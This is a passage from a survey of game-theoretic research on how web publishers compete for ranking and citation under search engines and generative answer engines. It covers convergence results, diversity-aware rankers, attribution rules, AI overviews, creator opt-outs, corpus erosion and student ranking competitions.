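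The proof rules out cycles. A publisher with the only top-quality page on the most popular topic would never leave for a less popular one, so the best quality on the most popular topic cannot fall during a cycle. The same argument then applies to each less popular topic in turn. Publishers in a cycle could therefore only join and leave ties. Each departure would have to lead to a tie worth more than the one before it, which cannot continue forever because there are finitely many topics.

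The result holds whether publishers want exposure or clicks, but the two motives can lead them to write different pages. In one example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, three topics attract 50%, 30% and 20% of queries. Publisher 2 writes about the largest. Publisher 1 has a quality of 0.4 on the second topic and 0.8 on the third. If it wants exposure, it chooses the second topic, which attracts more queries. If it wants clicks and readers click in proportion to quality, it chooses the third, because 0.2 × 0.8 is more than 0.3 × 0.4.

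This convergence can fail under a smoother ranker. Suppose publishers who write on the same topic share its queries in proportion to their pages' quality. The following cycle uses the construction of Ben-Porat and colleagues, with numbers chosen to fit it. Topics 1, 2 and 3 attract 52%, 25% and 23% of queries. On topic 1, publishers 1 and 2 each have quality 0.9 and publisher 3 has 0.45. On topic 2, publisher 2 has 0.45 and publisher 4 has 0.05. On topic 3, publisher 4 has 0.45 and publisher 3 has 0.05. All other qualities are 0. Publishers 1, 2 and 3 start on topic 1, and publisher 4 starts on topic 2.

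| Move | Who moves | From | To | Share of all queries before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Publisher 2 | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | 20.8%, 22.5% |
| **2** | Publisher 3 | Topic 1 | Topic 3 | 17.3%, 23% |
| **3** | Publisher 4 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | 2.5%, 20.7% |
| **4** | Publisher 2 | Topic 2 | Topic 1 | 25%, 26% |
| **5** | Publisher 3 | Topic 3 | Topic 1 | 2.3%, 10.4% |
| **6** | Publisher 4 | Topic 3 | Topic 2 | 23%, 25% |

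After move 6, every publisher is back where it started. Under the PRP, publisher 3 would earn nothing on topic 1, so it would move to topic 3 and the game would end. But readers of topics 2 and 3 would then get pages of quality 0.05, although publishers 2 and 4 could have written pages of quality 0.45 for them. The game can therefore be stable under the PRP and still leave topics poorly covered, at least when publishers care only about exposure.

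Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that such cycles exist for every continuous scoring rule of this type that gives a perfect page more than twice the score of a worthless one. A ranker that ignores quality and picks at random among the pages on the topic always leads exposure-seeking publishers to a stable outcome, but it gives them no reason to write well.

### Publishers with a document they would rather keep

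In Madmon and colleagues' game, documents and the reader's need are points in a k-dimensional space, like the numerical representations that neural rankers use. A publisher's payoff is its probability of ranking first, minus λ times the distance between its current document and its preferred initial document. Distance is the average squared difference across the dimensions.

Ranking the closest document first fails here because a tiny lead wins everything, as the example of two publishers on a line showed. In the simulations, two publishers start at random points in two dimensions and take turns choosing the best step from a fixed list. Under the PRP, most runs never settled within 1,000 steps. The publishers edge past each other towards the reader's need until one gives up and returns towards its initial document. The winner then retreats too, keeping just enough of a lead, until the loser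 sees a chance to overtake and comes back. Readers get an almost perfect page just before each retreat and a much worse one after it. Nearly all the runs that did settle stopped at once because the publisher behind could not overtake in a single step, so even those runs are little evidence that the PRP is stable.

Madmon and colleagues propose two smoother families. The softmax ranker gives each document a score of e^(−βd), where d is its distance from the reader's need, and ranks it first with a probability equal to its share of the total score. A larger β makes the ranker more selective, and as β grows without limit it becomes the PRP. The linear ranker gives each of n publishers a probability of

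1/n + a × (average distance of the other documents − own distance),

where a is at most 1/n so that no probability is negative.

Under the linear ranker, a rival's document adds to or subtracts from a publisher's payoff but does not change which document is best for that publisher, so each publisher has one best document whatever the others do. With a = 1/n, this document is an average of the ideal answer and the publisher's initial document, weighted in the ratio 1 to λn. The game also has a potential function, so any sequence of improving revisions eventually stops, provided publishers ignore gains below some fixed size.

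In the example on the line, both publishers preferred to stay at 0, the ideal answer was at 1 and λ was 0.6. Under the linear ranker, both publishers move to 1/(1 + 1.2), or about 0.45, and stay there. Relevance, defined as 1 minus the squared distance from the ideal answer, is then 0.70. With ten publishers, each would move only to 0.14 and relevance would be 0.27, because the linear ranker cannot reward any publisher much when there are many competitors. It seems usable only in niches with few publishers.

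The softmax ranker can reward relevance more strongly. In the same two-publisher example, setting the gain from a small move equal to its cost gives a stable document at β/(β + 4λ). With β = 10, the document is at 0.81 and its relevance is 0.96. When β exceeds about 25, this outcome is no longer stable, because staying there costs each publisher more than half a win and each would do better at 0. The operator therefore needs a β high enough to make publishers write relevant pages but low enough to keep them from giving up.

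Publishers are not guaranteed to settle under softmax. Madmon and colleagues found a game with β = 5 in which two publishers can cycle, each alternating between two almost identical documents. But each move gains very little, and every softmax run settled in their reported two-publisher simulations. With β at 5 or 10, readers did better in the long run than under the PRP, but publishers ended up further from the documents they preferred. A low β reverses this, so the operator also has to decide how much weight to give publishers' interests.

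### Publishers who learn from past rounds

In the linear and softmax simulations, publishers revise one at a time. In *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2024), all publishers revise in every round using a learning algorithm. A publisher's regret is the payoff it would have had from keeping the best single document throughout, minus the payoff it actually had. Without costs, a publisher that won three rounds out of ten when one fixed document would have won five has a regret of 2. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero. The paper presents this as a model of search consultants, whose clients judge them in hindsight.

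This model uses a proportional ranker. It scores each document with a function g that decreases with the document's distance from the reader's need, and a document's probability of ranking first is its share of the total score. The model also allows several needs, in which case publishers care about their average probability of ranking first across them.

By the main theorem, every no-regret algorithm leads to an equilibrium if g is concave, meaning that the score falls at a constant or increasing rate as distance grows. If g is not concave, there is some game in which a publisher's payoff lacks the shape the proof requires, although learning may still reach an equilibrium there. The theorem does not cover the softmax score, which is not concave.

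The table compares the rankers when two documents are at distances of 0.1 and 0.3. The last three rankers use concave scores from the follow-up. The follow-up adds tiny constants to two of these scores to keep them positive.

| Ranker | Closer document ranks first | Farther document ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| PRP | 100% | 0% |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Linear, a = 1/2 | 60% | 40% |
| Proportional to 1 − d | 56% | 44% |
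| Proportional to ln(2 − d) | 55% | 45% |
| Proportional to √(1 − d) | 53% | 47% |

The drawback of concavity is that a document at distance 0.1 must have more than 90% of the score of a perfect document. If only those two compete, the perfect one ranks first at most 53% of the time, so almost half of readers see the other one first. This limit applies to any proportional ranker with the guarantee, however the operator tunes it.

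In simulations, mostly with three publishers and three needs, Madmon and colleagues found that scores that split exposure more evenly left publishers better off and readers worse off. These scores also slowed convergence, because small edits changed the ranking less. Adding publishers made readers worse off, because each publisher had less to gain from competing and stayed closer to its initial document.

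The guarantee also covers only the average of each publisher's documents over all rounds. That average could settle while the documents keep changing, although in the simulations the documents settled too. Madmon and colleagues suggest that a publisher could stop learning after enough rounds and publish its average document. Averaging is easy when documents are represented as points in a space, but it is unclear how to average drafts of a real web page.

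### Why the convergence results disagree

Ben-Porat and colleagues present convergence as an advantage of the PRP, while Madmon and colleagues describe the PRP as a source of instability. Each claim holds in its own model. Ben-Porat and colleagues give publishers a finite list of topics, one topic per page, a fixed quality on each topic and no cost for switching. A publisher therefore cannot beat a rival by slightly improving its page, and a winner gains nothing by making its page slightly worse. In the game with initial documents, either change can benefit a publisher.

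Small adjustments alone do not cause an endless race. If λ were 0, all publishers could write the ideal answer to a single query and share first place. The race is endless only if the winner has a reason to do no more than necessary. When publishers have initial documents, that reason is the penalty for departing from them, and in the multiple-query game it is the limited space on one page.

The results for proportional rankers differ for a related reason. Sharing queries in proportion to quality produced the six-move cycle above, but the almost identical rule of sharing in proportion to 1 − d has a convergence guarantee in the follow-up. Publishers there can approach an equilibrium gradually, whereas a publisher choosing between three topics can only switch from one to another, and each switch changes the others' payoffs by a large amount.

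The model with gradual changes and a cost seems more realistic for most web pages, since most publishers can edit a paragraph but few switch subject entirely. The topic model fits better when a publisher is deciding which new page to write. An operator would need to know which of these decisions is more common before acting on either result.

### Ranking for variety

Search engines can also promote variety by scoring each result according to what the results above it already cover. Reinman and colleagues study two standard methods. Both treat a query as a set of weighted aspects, such as price and colour for a phone, and fill the list from the top.

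The xQuAD method scores a document by adding its average similarity to the aspects to a second version of that average, in which an aspect counts for less if higher-ranked documents already cover it. The xMMR method also starts from average similarity, but adds a bonus for differing from the most similar document ranked above it. In the game, each publisher earns the value that readers get from its document at its rank, and a fixed order among publishers breaks ties.

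With xQuAD, if the aspects lie symmetrically around their average, every publisher's best document is at that average, whatever the others write. This outcome is stable, but it gives readers no variety because all the publishers write the same document.

When aspects have unequal weights, there may be no stable outcome. Reinman and colleagues give an example with three publishers and documents on a line from 0 to 1. One aspect is at 0 with weight 0.75, and the other is at 1 with weight 0.25. The two terms of the xQuAD score count equally. Publisher 1, who wins all ties, writes at 0.25 and always ranks first, so the other two compete for second place. The score for second place is highest at about 0.33, but the reward for ranking second is highest at 0.75, where a document adds most to what readers have already seen.

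Suppose publisher 2 writes at 0.75. Publisher 3 can take second place by writing slightly closer to 0.33, giving up almost no reward. Publisher 2 responds in the same way, and both keep moving toward 0.33. If publisher 2 reaches 0.33, publisher 3 cannot outscore it and does best by accepting third place with a document at about 0.93. Publisher 2 then has no close rival and returns to 0.75, where publisher 3 can undercut it again. The same cycle occurs in the game with initial documents, although here the publishers also earn something for second and third place.

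With two publishers, the xMMR method does better. A stable outcome always exists, and the documents in it always differ because a copy of a higher-ranked document earns nothing. With three publishers, xMMR too can lack a stable outcome. Reinman and colleagues show, partly by numerical calculation, that none exists when two equally important aspects lie at 0 and 0.1.

Their remedy, which they call utility-induced ranking, is to score documents for each position by exactly what readers would gain from them there. For xQuAD, this means dropping the term for plain similarity and keeping the one that discounts aspects already covered. The score and the reward for second place then both peak at 0.75, so publisher 2 can write there without being outscored. Applying their formula once more puts publisher 3 at 0.25, the same point as publisher 1.

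A stable outcome always exists under this construction if a document is worth no less in a higher position and its value does not depend on the documents below it. In one such outcome, the publisher who is first in the tie-breaking order writes the best document for first place, the next writes the best document for second place given that one, and so on. No publisher can displace one above it, and none gains by moving down. Reinman and colleagues also simulated revisions with 2 to 10 publishers, and every run converged.

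Stability still does not guarantee variety. When aspects are symmetric, the modified xQuAD again makes every publisher write the same document, although the modified xMMR always keeps documents distinct. The guarantee of stability also assumes that the operator knows how much readers value each aspect, that publishers' rewards match that value, and that ties follow a fixed order. It is not yet known whether random ranking could ease the conflict between variety and stability.

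In the three-publisher example, variety lowers the second result's average similarity to the aspects. A document at 0.75 has an average similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.81 for another copy of the top document. But readers interested in the less common aspect do much better. On the model's scale from 0 to 1, the three results together cover 0.98 of what they want, compared with 0.82 if all three documents were at 0.25. Readers interested in the common aspect lose almost nothing, because the top result already serves them well.

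## Models of publishers competing for citation in generated answers

Dekel and colleagues model generative search, where publishers compete for attribution, with a platform that credits documents for being close to its answer. The platform writes that answer from the same documents, so a publisher who revises its page also changes the answer that other publishers' pages are compared with. The ranking rules discussed so far instead compare documents with something publishers cannot change, such as a query or a reader's need.

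### The attribution game

The question and the documents are points in a space, and distance is measured as in the earlier game with initial documents. The game has four steps.

1. Each of the n publishers chooses a document.
2. The platform retrieves the k documents closest to the question.
3. It produces the answer, which is also a point in the space: α × (average of the k retrieved documents) + (1 − α) × z. Here z is the platform's own belief, such as what its language model learned in training, and α is the weight on the documents.
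4. It divides one unit of credit among all n publishers according to how close their documents are to the answer.

A publisher's payoff is its credit minus the same penalty as before, λ times the distance between its published document and its initial one. User welfare is a weighted average of the answer's relevance to the question and the credited documents' relevance to the answer, each measured as 1 minus a distance. Dekel and colleagues suggest that a medical service might put more weight on its citations.

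If α is 0 and z coincides with the question, the answer never moves and this is the earlier game again.

### Three publishers on a line

Suppose documents lie on a line from 0 to 1, the question is at 1, and three publishers have initial documents at 0, 0.3 and 0.9. Publisher 3 would come first in a list ranked by closeness to the question. If the platform instead averages all three documents and adds nothing of its own (k = 3, α = 1), the answer is at 0.4, closest to publisher 2's document. The question then has no effect on the answer, and a publisher gains by being typical of the corpus.

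The question matters again if the platform retrieves only some of the documents or gives weight to its own belief. With k = 1 and α = 1, the answer is publisher 3's document. With k = 3, α = 0.5 and a belief at 1, the answer is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. Publisher 3 is again the closest, at a distance of 0.04, compared with 0.16 and 0.49 for the other two.

The welfare measure can reward a well-sourced answer to the wrong question. When the answer is at 0.4, its relevance to the question is only 0.64, but a citation of publisher 2 still has a relevance of 0.99, because the measure compares the citation with the answer.

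### When the closest document gets all the credit

Suppose λ is 0.5, and the platform averages all three documents and gives all the credit to the one closest to the average. A publisher can then take the credit by moving its document to the midpoint of the other two, because that midpoint is then the average of all three.

Publisher 1 moves from 0 to 0.6, halfway between 0.3 and 0.9. The answer is now at 0.6 too, and publisher 1 earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82. Publisher 2 then moves to 0.75, halfway between 0.6 and 0.9, and takes all the credit from publisher 1. Publisher 3 moves to 0.675, and so on. Dekel and colleagues use a sequence of this kind to prove that publishers can keep revising indefinitely. Unlike in the cycles in the ranking games, the documents here close in on 0.7. After a few rounds a reader would hardly notice the edits, but they still change which publisher gets the citation.

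In this example's stable outcomes, all three publishers write the same document. Each gets a third of the credit, and one that moves away ends up further from the new average than the other two. The three can settle on any shared point from about 0.08 to 0.82, regardless of where the question lies. Outside that range, at least one of them would do better by returning to its initial document.

There may be no stable outcome if the publishers' initial documents are far apart and the penalty for changing them is large enough. Dekel and colleagues prove this for five publishers, four of whom prefer to write at 0 and one at 1, when λ is above 0.8 and at most 1. If all five share a document, each earns 0.2, but wherever that document is on the line, 0.2 is too little to offset at least one publisher's penalty.

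When the platform retrieves fewer documents, publishers compete to be among those retrieved. Suppose the question is at 1, publisher 1 prefers to write there, publishers 2 and 3 prefer to write at 0, λ is 1, and the platform averages the two documents closest to the question. Publisher 1 stays at 1 and is always retrieved. If publisher 2 moves to 0.1, the answer is at 0.55, halfway between the documents of publishers 1 and 2, so those two split the credit and publisher 3 gets none. Publisher 3 can then take publisher 2's place by moving to 0.11.

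The two publishers keep overtaking each other until they reach about 0.71, where half the credit no longer covers the cost. The one behind then returns to 0, the leader drops to just above 0, and the cycle repeats. The answer users get ranges from about 0.5 to 0.85, depending on when they ask. Dekel and colleagues prove that this game has no stable outcome for any λ above 1/3.

### Softmax and linear rules

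The softmax rule now uses distance from the answer, and a larger β again favours the closest documents more. Dekel and colleagues prove that this rule does not always produce a potential game, whether the platform uses all the documents or only some. The only exception is the version that ignores distance and gives every publisher an equal share. They also construct endless sequences of profitable revisions for a large enough β.

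One such sequence occurs with λ = 0.5, β = 20 and initial documents at 1, 0 and 0, when the platform averages all three documents. It starts with publisher 1 at 0.4 and the others at 0. Publisher 1 gets about 15% of the credit, which does not cover its costs, so it goes back to 1, raising the answer to 0.33. Publisher 3 then moves to 0.4 and takes nearly all the credit. Publisher 1 returns to 0.4 to share it, which leaves publisher 3 with 43%. Publisher 3 can get the same share at 0 at no cost, so it goes back there. Publisher 1 is then at 0.4 and the others are at 0, as at the start of the sequence.

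The linear rule also measures distance from the answer, and its constant a has a similar role. If the platform uses every document (k = n), the game again has a potential function, so a stable outcome exists and the earlier convergence guarantee still holds. The potential function increases as documents move closer to the platform's belief, to each other and to their own initial versions.

The table shows the stable documents that follow from this potential for the three publishers at 0, 0.3 and 0.9. The question and the platform belief are both at 1, with λ = 0.5 and a = 1/3.

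| Weight on documents (α) | Stable documents | Answer | Relevance of answer | Publishers' total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4, 0.58, 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.283, 0.483, 0.883 | 0.775 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.325, 0.775 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

With α = 0, all three publishers move towards the question. With α = 1, they move a quarter of the way towards their common average. This takes little effort, but the answer stays where it was before anyone revised, so users don't benefit.

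The guarantee no longer holds when the platform retrieves only some of the documents. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three publishers and k = 2, in which the question and all three initial documents are at 0.5 and the penalty for changing a document is almost zero. The publishers could all stay at 0.5, but if they start elsewhere, they can cycle through eight sets of documents, with each move improving the payoff of the publisher that makes it. A publisher can gain by pulling the answer away from a rival, even if its own document gets no closer to the answer. In the first step, for example, publisher 2 moves from 0.2 to 0.4 and ends up further from the answer than before, but publisher 1 loses more.

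Convergence is guaranteed only when the rule is linear and the platform uses every competing document. A specialist service with a handful of sources might use them all, but a search of the open Web would not.

### What the simulations found

Dekel and colleagues simulated 500 games for each setting, with five publishers, two dimensions, λ = 0.5, and a random question and initial documents. They used the same revision procedure and limit of 1,000 rounds as in the simulations of the earlier game.

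When the answer used all five documents, every run settled under the softmax and linear rules, but almost none settled when the closest document got all the credit. When fewer documents were retrieved, some softmax and linear runs also failed to settle. Giving the documents more weight relative to the platform's belief did not make runs less likely to settle, but it left publishers better off and made answers less relevant to the question, as in the table.

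Giving all the credit to the closest document was often the best rule for users, although competition under it almost never settled. It produced more relevant answers and more relevant citations than either smooth rule when the platform's belief had some weight, but less relevant answers when the belief had none. Publishers did much worse under it because they had to move much further from their initial documents to get any credit.

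Part of this difference is probably because the smooth rules rewarded relevance only weakly. The main simulations used β = 1, which gives a document at distance 0.1 from the answer only 22% more credit than one at 0.3. Increasing β made citations more relevant and publishers worse off, and every run still converged, but Dekel and colleagues tested values only up to 2. Higher values served readers well in the earlier game, so a more selective softmax rule might remove much of the difference here, although the cycle at β = 20 shows that convergence is not guaranteed.

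The best design depends on how much weight each party's welfare gets. Giving all the credit to the closest document was best when publishers' welfare had little weight, softmax was best when it had a lot, and the linear rule was best when the weights were more even. Using more documents was better for publishers, while using fewer generally made the answer more relevant, although two documents gave better answers than one.

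The differences between the rules also shrank as Dekel and colleagues added dimensions. Real embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural systems use to represent text, often have hundreds of dimensions, so the choice of rule may matter less in practice. Dekel and colleagues do not settle whether it does, because the way they scale distance could also explain why the differences shrank.

### An average in place of a language model

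Dekel and colleagues use an average because the behaviour of a language model is too complex to analyse in this way. They cite a 1971 method that represents relevant documents by their average, and later work in which averages of document embeddings approximated the embedding of a summary. An average can capture what an answer is about, but it models the answer's claims poorly. If one page gives a museum's closing time as five o'clock and another as seven, a language model may pick one or report both, but it would not normally give the average, six o'clock.

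The race to the midpoint arises because the answer shifts by a fixed fraction of every edit, so it may not occur if the model copies a claim from one source and ignores the rest. The race to be one of the k retrieved documents seems more robust, because it mainly requires that the platform leave some documents out.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, provide evidence that retrieval is the more important step. They collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, then replayed the same questions on ChatGPT and Gemini through interfaces that show the searches behind each answer. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. All 22,315 addresses cited in the main replay had appeared in the replay's own search results. In the attribution game, by contrast, a document the platform did not retrieve can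 still receive credit, and under softmax it always receives some.

Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them, while page properties explained 2.8%. ChatGPT cited 44% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those it ranked 11th to 20th. These rates seem to fit a model in which the chance of citation falls gradually with rank better than one in which a single page wins.

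Chen and Koudas also found that the answer depends on factors that an average does not capture. They gave ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders, and it cited a given source 60% of the time when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Order had no such effect on Gemini's model. Both models also ranked products differently when given the brand names, although the facts were identical. These tests used the small models available through the companies' interfaces, so larger ones may behave differently.

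A second simplification is that a document has only a position. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) instead gives each document a quality and a degree of manipulation, meaning features that attract citations without helping the user. The platform chooses how strongly to penalise manipulation. If better documents tend to be more manipulated, the penalty removes useful sources, so the best penalty weakens as this correlation rises and is zero beyond a certain point. When Xu and colleagues let language models rewrite pages over five rounds, the pages accumulated unsupported claims. In the attribution game, such a page could be very close to the answer and count as highly relevant.

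### Can publishers know where they stand?

The attribution game also assumes that publishers know the position of the question, their own documents and those of their rivals, and how the platform will combine them. Some earlier models assumed even more because, as Reinman and colleagues point out, they let every publisher know which documents were truly relevant. The attribution game's assumption is still a strong one for a commercial answer service.

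Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT turned each question into about four search queries. When they asked the same question twice on the same day, the queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. A publisher that measured how close its page was to the original question would therefore learn little about how well the page matched the next set of queries.

Public embeddings would not help publishers much either. The embedding similarity between a page and ChatGPT's queries had a correlation of only 0.20 with the page's rank in ChatGPT's results. Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched users' questions did get more citations, so publishers can know roughly which direction to move in, but they probably can't make the tiny, exact moves that the endless races depend on. Dekel and colleagues suggest that less informed publishers might make the system more stable, but nobody has shown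 this for their game.

### AI overviews and the effort of writing

In the attribution game, every publisher keeps competing, and the platform always has one unit of credit to give out. If users read the answer without visiting the sources, publishers may have less reason to write well.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, study how publishers compete when search engines place AI overviews, which are generated summaries, above the ordinary results. Publishers choose how much effort to put into a page, and the search engine ranks pages by effort. A page's expected clicks equal its effort multiplied by the probability that users look at its rank. If all publishers have the same costs, no outcome in which each chooses a fixed level of effort is stable, because a publisher tied with a rival can get ahead with slightly more effort. Wu and colleagues prove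 that the game has exactly one mixed equilibrium, in which all publishers draw their effort at random from the same distribution.

In an example with two publishers, users look at the first page with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, and effort x reduces a publisher's payoff by x². Solving the model gives efforts between 0.15 and 0.56, with an average of 0.39. If an overview reduces both probabilities by a third, every effort falls by a third and the average falls to 0.26. If the overview also cites the first page, raising the probability that users look at it from 0.4 to 0.5, average effort rises to 0.31.

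Wu and colleagues propose a citation rule that gives every page except the last-ranked one the same expected increase in attention. They prove that this rule earns the search engine more than an overview without citations, under conditions that their click experiment supported. A similar payment rule, which pays every publisher except the last the same rate per unit of effort, is optimal under some assumptions about costs. Both rules leave last place unrewarded, so publishers still have an incentive to avoid it. In calculations using attention rates from the click experiment, overviews without citations or payments lowered the search engine's long-run profit, and adding citations and payments raised it in a range of settings.

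Citing publishers is therefore partly in the search engine's own interest, since the quality of the overview in the model depends on publishers' average effort. But publishers in the model can only reduce their effort and cannot keep their pages out of the overview.

### Publishers who can refuse to share

In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) model a platform where creators choose both the quality of their content and how much of it the platform's AI may use. YouTube, for instance, lets its creators opt out of AI training. Creators and the AI divide users' attention in proportion to quality, and the AI's quality depends on the total quality of what creators share. The platform pays a fraction ρ of its AI revenue to creators who share, in proportion to their contributions.

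For a given quality, a creator's best choice is almost always to share everything or nothing. It shares everything if ρ is above a threshold, which is its own quality divided by the combined quality of all human content and the AI content made from other creators' work. Large creators therefore have higher thresholds, since they have more of their own audience to lose to a better AI.

Sharing can spread even though it harms everyone who does it. Suppose four creators have qualities of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the AI's quality is the sum of the qualities of those who share, and ρ is 0.35. If nobody shares, the thresholds are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so the three smaller creators, whose thresholds are below ρ, start sharing. The AI now has a quality of 4, which lowers the largest creator's threshold to 4/12, or 0.33. It shares too, because that raises its portion of the platform's total traffic revenue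 from 33.3% to 33.75%, still below the 50% it had before anyone shared. With their qualities unchanged, all four creators now earn about a third less than at the start. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this cascade to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

The loss is this large partly because users in the main model come to the platform only for human content, so a better AI takes attention from creators without bringing in new users. If a better AI did attract users, some of them would also read the creators' work.

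Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that with enough creators, all of them sharing can be an equilibrium even when ρ is small, because one creator's refusal makes little difference to the AI. But low payments reduce the quality of what creators make, at least when their costs are equal. In simulations, a stronger AI lowered the minimum payment needed for everyone to share but raised the payment at which the platform earned the most. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues, 2024) also studies a writer whose work strengthens an AI competitor, but there the writer decides what to produce over time.

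Paying creators can also speed up their replacement by AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models two creators who sell directly to customers and compete with an AI that uses their work. Without payments, the AI's owner has to leave each creator enough direct sales to cover the costs of taking part in the platform. Once a share of AI revenue covers those costs, the owner can set a price at which the weaker creator sells nothing directly and stays on the platform only as a supplier to the AI.

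### Erosion of the corpus

In *When Search Eats the Web*, Peyronnet (2026) asks what happens to the whole corpus when publishers can block a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages. The central quantity is the extraction rate, e, the share of a page's value that the engine keeps without sending a visit back. A traditional search engine has a rate of 0, and one whose answers replace every visit has a rate of 1.

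A publisher of quality θ, between 0 and 1, earns r(1 − e)θ if it stays open to the crawler. If it closes, it earns ωθ − κ from subscriptions or licences, where κ is a fixed cost. In Peyronnet's example, r is 1, ω is 0.6 and κ is 0.3. The best publisher earns 1 − e when open and 0.3 when closed, so it closes once e exceeds 0.7. A publisher of quality 0.5 would earn nothing by closing, so it never does. The best publishers therefore close first, and the average quality of the open corpus falls.

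Publishers who stay have less money for new content, and Peyronnet assumes that they also shift towards material that dates quickly, such as live data. The corpus survives as long as new content can replace what goes out of date. In the example, it settles at 92% of its maximum size with no extraction and at 33% when extraction (e) is 0.7. Above about 0.738, the corpus shrinks to nothing. Most of the decline happens before any publisher has blocked the crawler, so counting the sites that block it would give a late warning.

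A single engine that accounts for its long-run payoff stays below the limit. With several engines, each gains from its own extraction but bears only part of the damage to the shared corpus, like a boat in a common fishery. The extraction rates in the table below are Peyronnet's, and the other columns follow from the same parameters.

| Engines | Extraction rate | Corpus, as share of maximum | Engines' joint payoff (one engine = 100) |
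|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.537 | 63% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 52% | 95 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 36% | 74 |
| 6 to 17 | 0.700 | 33% | 69 |
| 20 | 0.704 | 30% | 62 |
| 50 | 0.724 | 14% | 28 |

The rate stays at 0.7 for 6 to 17 engines because a higher rate would start to drive out the best publishers. Engines that maximise only the current quality of their answers do more damage. With these parameters and seven or more such engines, each engine's best choice is to extract everything, whatever the others do, and the corpus disappears.

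Peyronnet assumes that users always prefer a direct answer for a given corpus. Even so, the extraction rate that is best for users in the long run is no higher than the rate a single far-sighted engine would choose, and usually lower, because users also value visits to the sources. An engine that adjusts its extraction rate to current user satisfaction would not find this rate, because satisfaction with any given corpus rises with extraction.

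The example's parameters are illustrative, so 0.738 is not an estimate for the Web. The extraction rate is hard to measure because it combines lost visits, retained value and publishers' reactions in one number. The assumption that revenue pays for new content fits newspapers better than hobbyists or sites that generate pages with AI at almost no cost. If there are many such sites, the corpus might stay the same size and decline mainly in quality. The table also assumes that engines have equal shares of users. An engine with most of the market bears most of the damage it causes, so it has a stronger incentive to limit extraction.

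Peyronnet discusses seven remedies, including a minimum number of visits sent back to sources, payment for each crawl, licences that pay for new content rather than archives, and collective bargaining by publishers. Payments can keep good publishers in the corpus and fund new work. With several engines, however, payments do not remove the incentive to extract too much, because each engine can still draw on content that the others pay to support.

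## Ranking competitions between people

Raifer and colleagues point out that too much changes on the Web at once for a commercial search engine's records to show clearly how publishers respond to rankings. Pages appear and disappear, the search engine alters its ranker, and publishers compete through links as well as text. The researchers therefore held a competition between students, controlling the ranker themselves and ranking documents by text alone. Others have since adapted the design to several queries and to planted documents. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a ranker that promotes variety.

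### How a competition runs

Each student gets a query and an example of a relevant text, then writes a plain text of up to 150 words. After every round, the students see all the texts entered for the query, in ranked order, and can revise their own. They don't know what the ranker measures. The researchers chose queries with commercial intent, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet", because real publishers are likely to compete for these.

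| Competition | Students | Competitors for each query | Queries | Rounds | Ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raifer and colleagues | 52 | 5 students, in one case 6 | 31 | 8 | Feature-based |
| Goren and Tennenholtz | 100 | 2 students, plus old or planted texts | 30 | 5 | Feature-based, or biased towards a sub-topic |
| Nachimovsky and Raiber | 84 | 2 or 3 students and 2 or 3 bots | 30 topics with 3 queries each | 10 | Feature-based, or BERT |
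| Mordo and colleagues | 40 | 4 students | 15 | 7 | Embedding-based, with or without a bonus for variety |

The feature-based rankers use LambdaMART, which combines measures such as query-word counts and text length using many small decision trees. BERT, a language model from 2018, estimates how well a text answers a query. Both were standard when the researchers used them but are now dated.

The students competed for bonus points on their course grade, and second place usually earned something. At first, Raifer and colleagues gave two thirds of a point for first place and one third for any other place, and many students barely changed their losing texts. From the fifth round, the top three places earned one point, two thirds and one third, and lower places earned nothing. Keyword stuffing had been falling but then began to rise. Publishers whose income depends on their ranking may therefore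 do more to raise their rank than the students did.

The competitions also involve far fewer documents than a Web search. Each query has at most six short texts, so a student can read every rival's text before revising. This is closer to the game's assumptions than to what most publishers can do.

### How losing texts changed

In the 2017 competition, 50 of the 52 students won at least one round, and nobody won more than 11 of a possible 24. Most students never stayed first for more than three rounds in a row.

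To study the revisions, Raifer and colleagues followed texts that lost at least four rounds in a row and then won. They measured, for example, what share of the query's words a text contained and how varied its vocabulary was. On most measures, the losing texts gradually moved towards the values of recent winners, whether they started above or below them. The winners' averages stayed about the same. This is the main evidence for herding among publishers who compete for one query.

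This evidence is limited because it includes only losers who later won. The ranker kept favoring similar features, so a student who found them by trial and error would also have ended up with a text like those of earlier winners. More direct evidence comes from Nachimovsky and Raiber's competitions, where some students could use AI writing tools. These students shared 44 of their prompts, 24 of which included at least one winning text from the previous round.

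The share of relevant texts generally fell over the eight rounds, which Raifer and colleagues attribute to search engine optimisation. But from the second round, their ranker also rewarded texts for differing from the example, which was itself relevant. Students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material, so this rule probably caused part of the decline.

### Why copying the winner can be reasonable

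Raifer and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for copying when publishers don't know where the ranker's peak is. They define regret as the payoff a publisher could have got if it had known the ranker, minus the payoff it got. In a minmax regret equilibrium, each publisher chooses the text that minimises its largest possible regret across every ranker that fits the results so far, given the other publishers' strategies.

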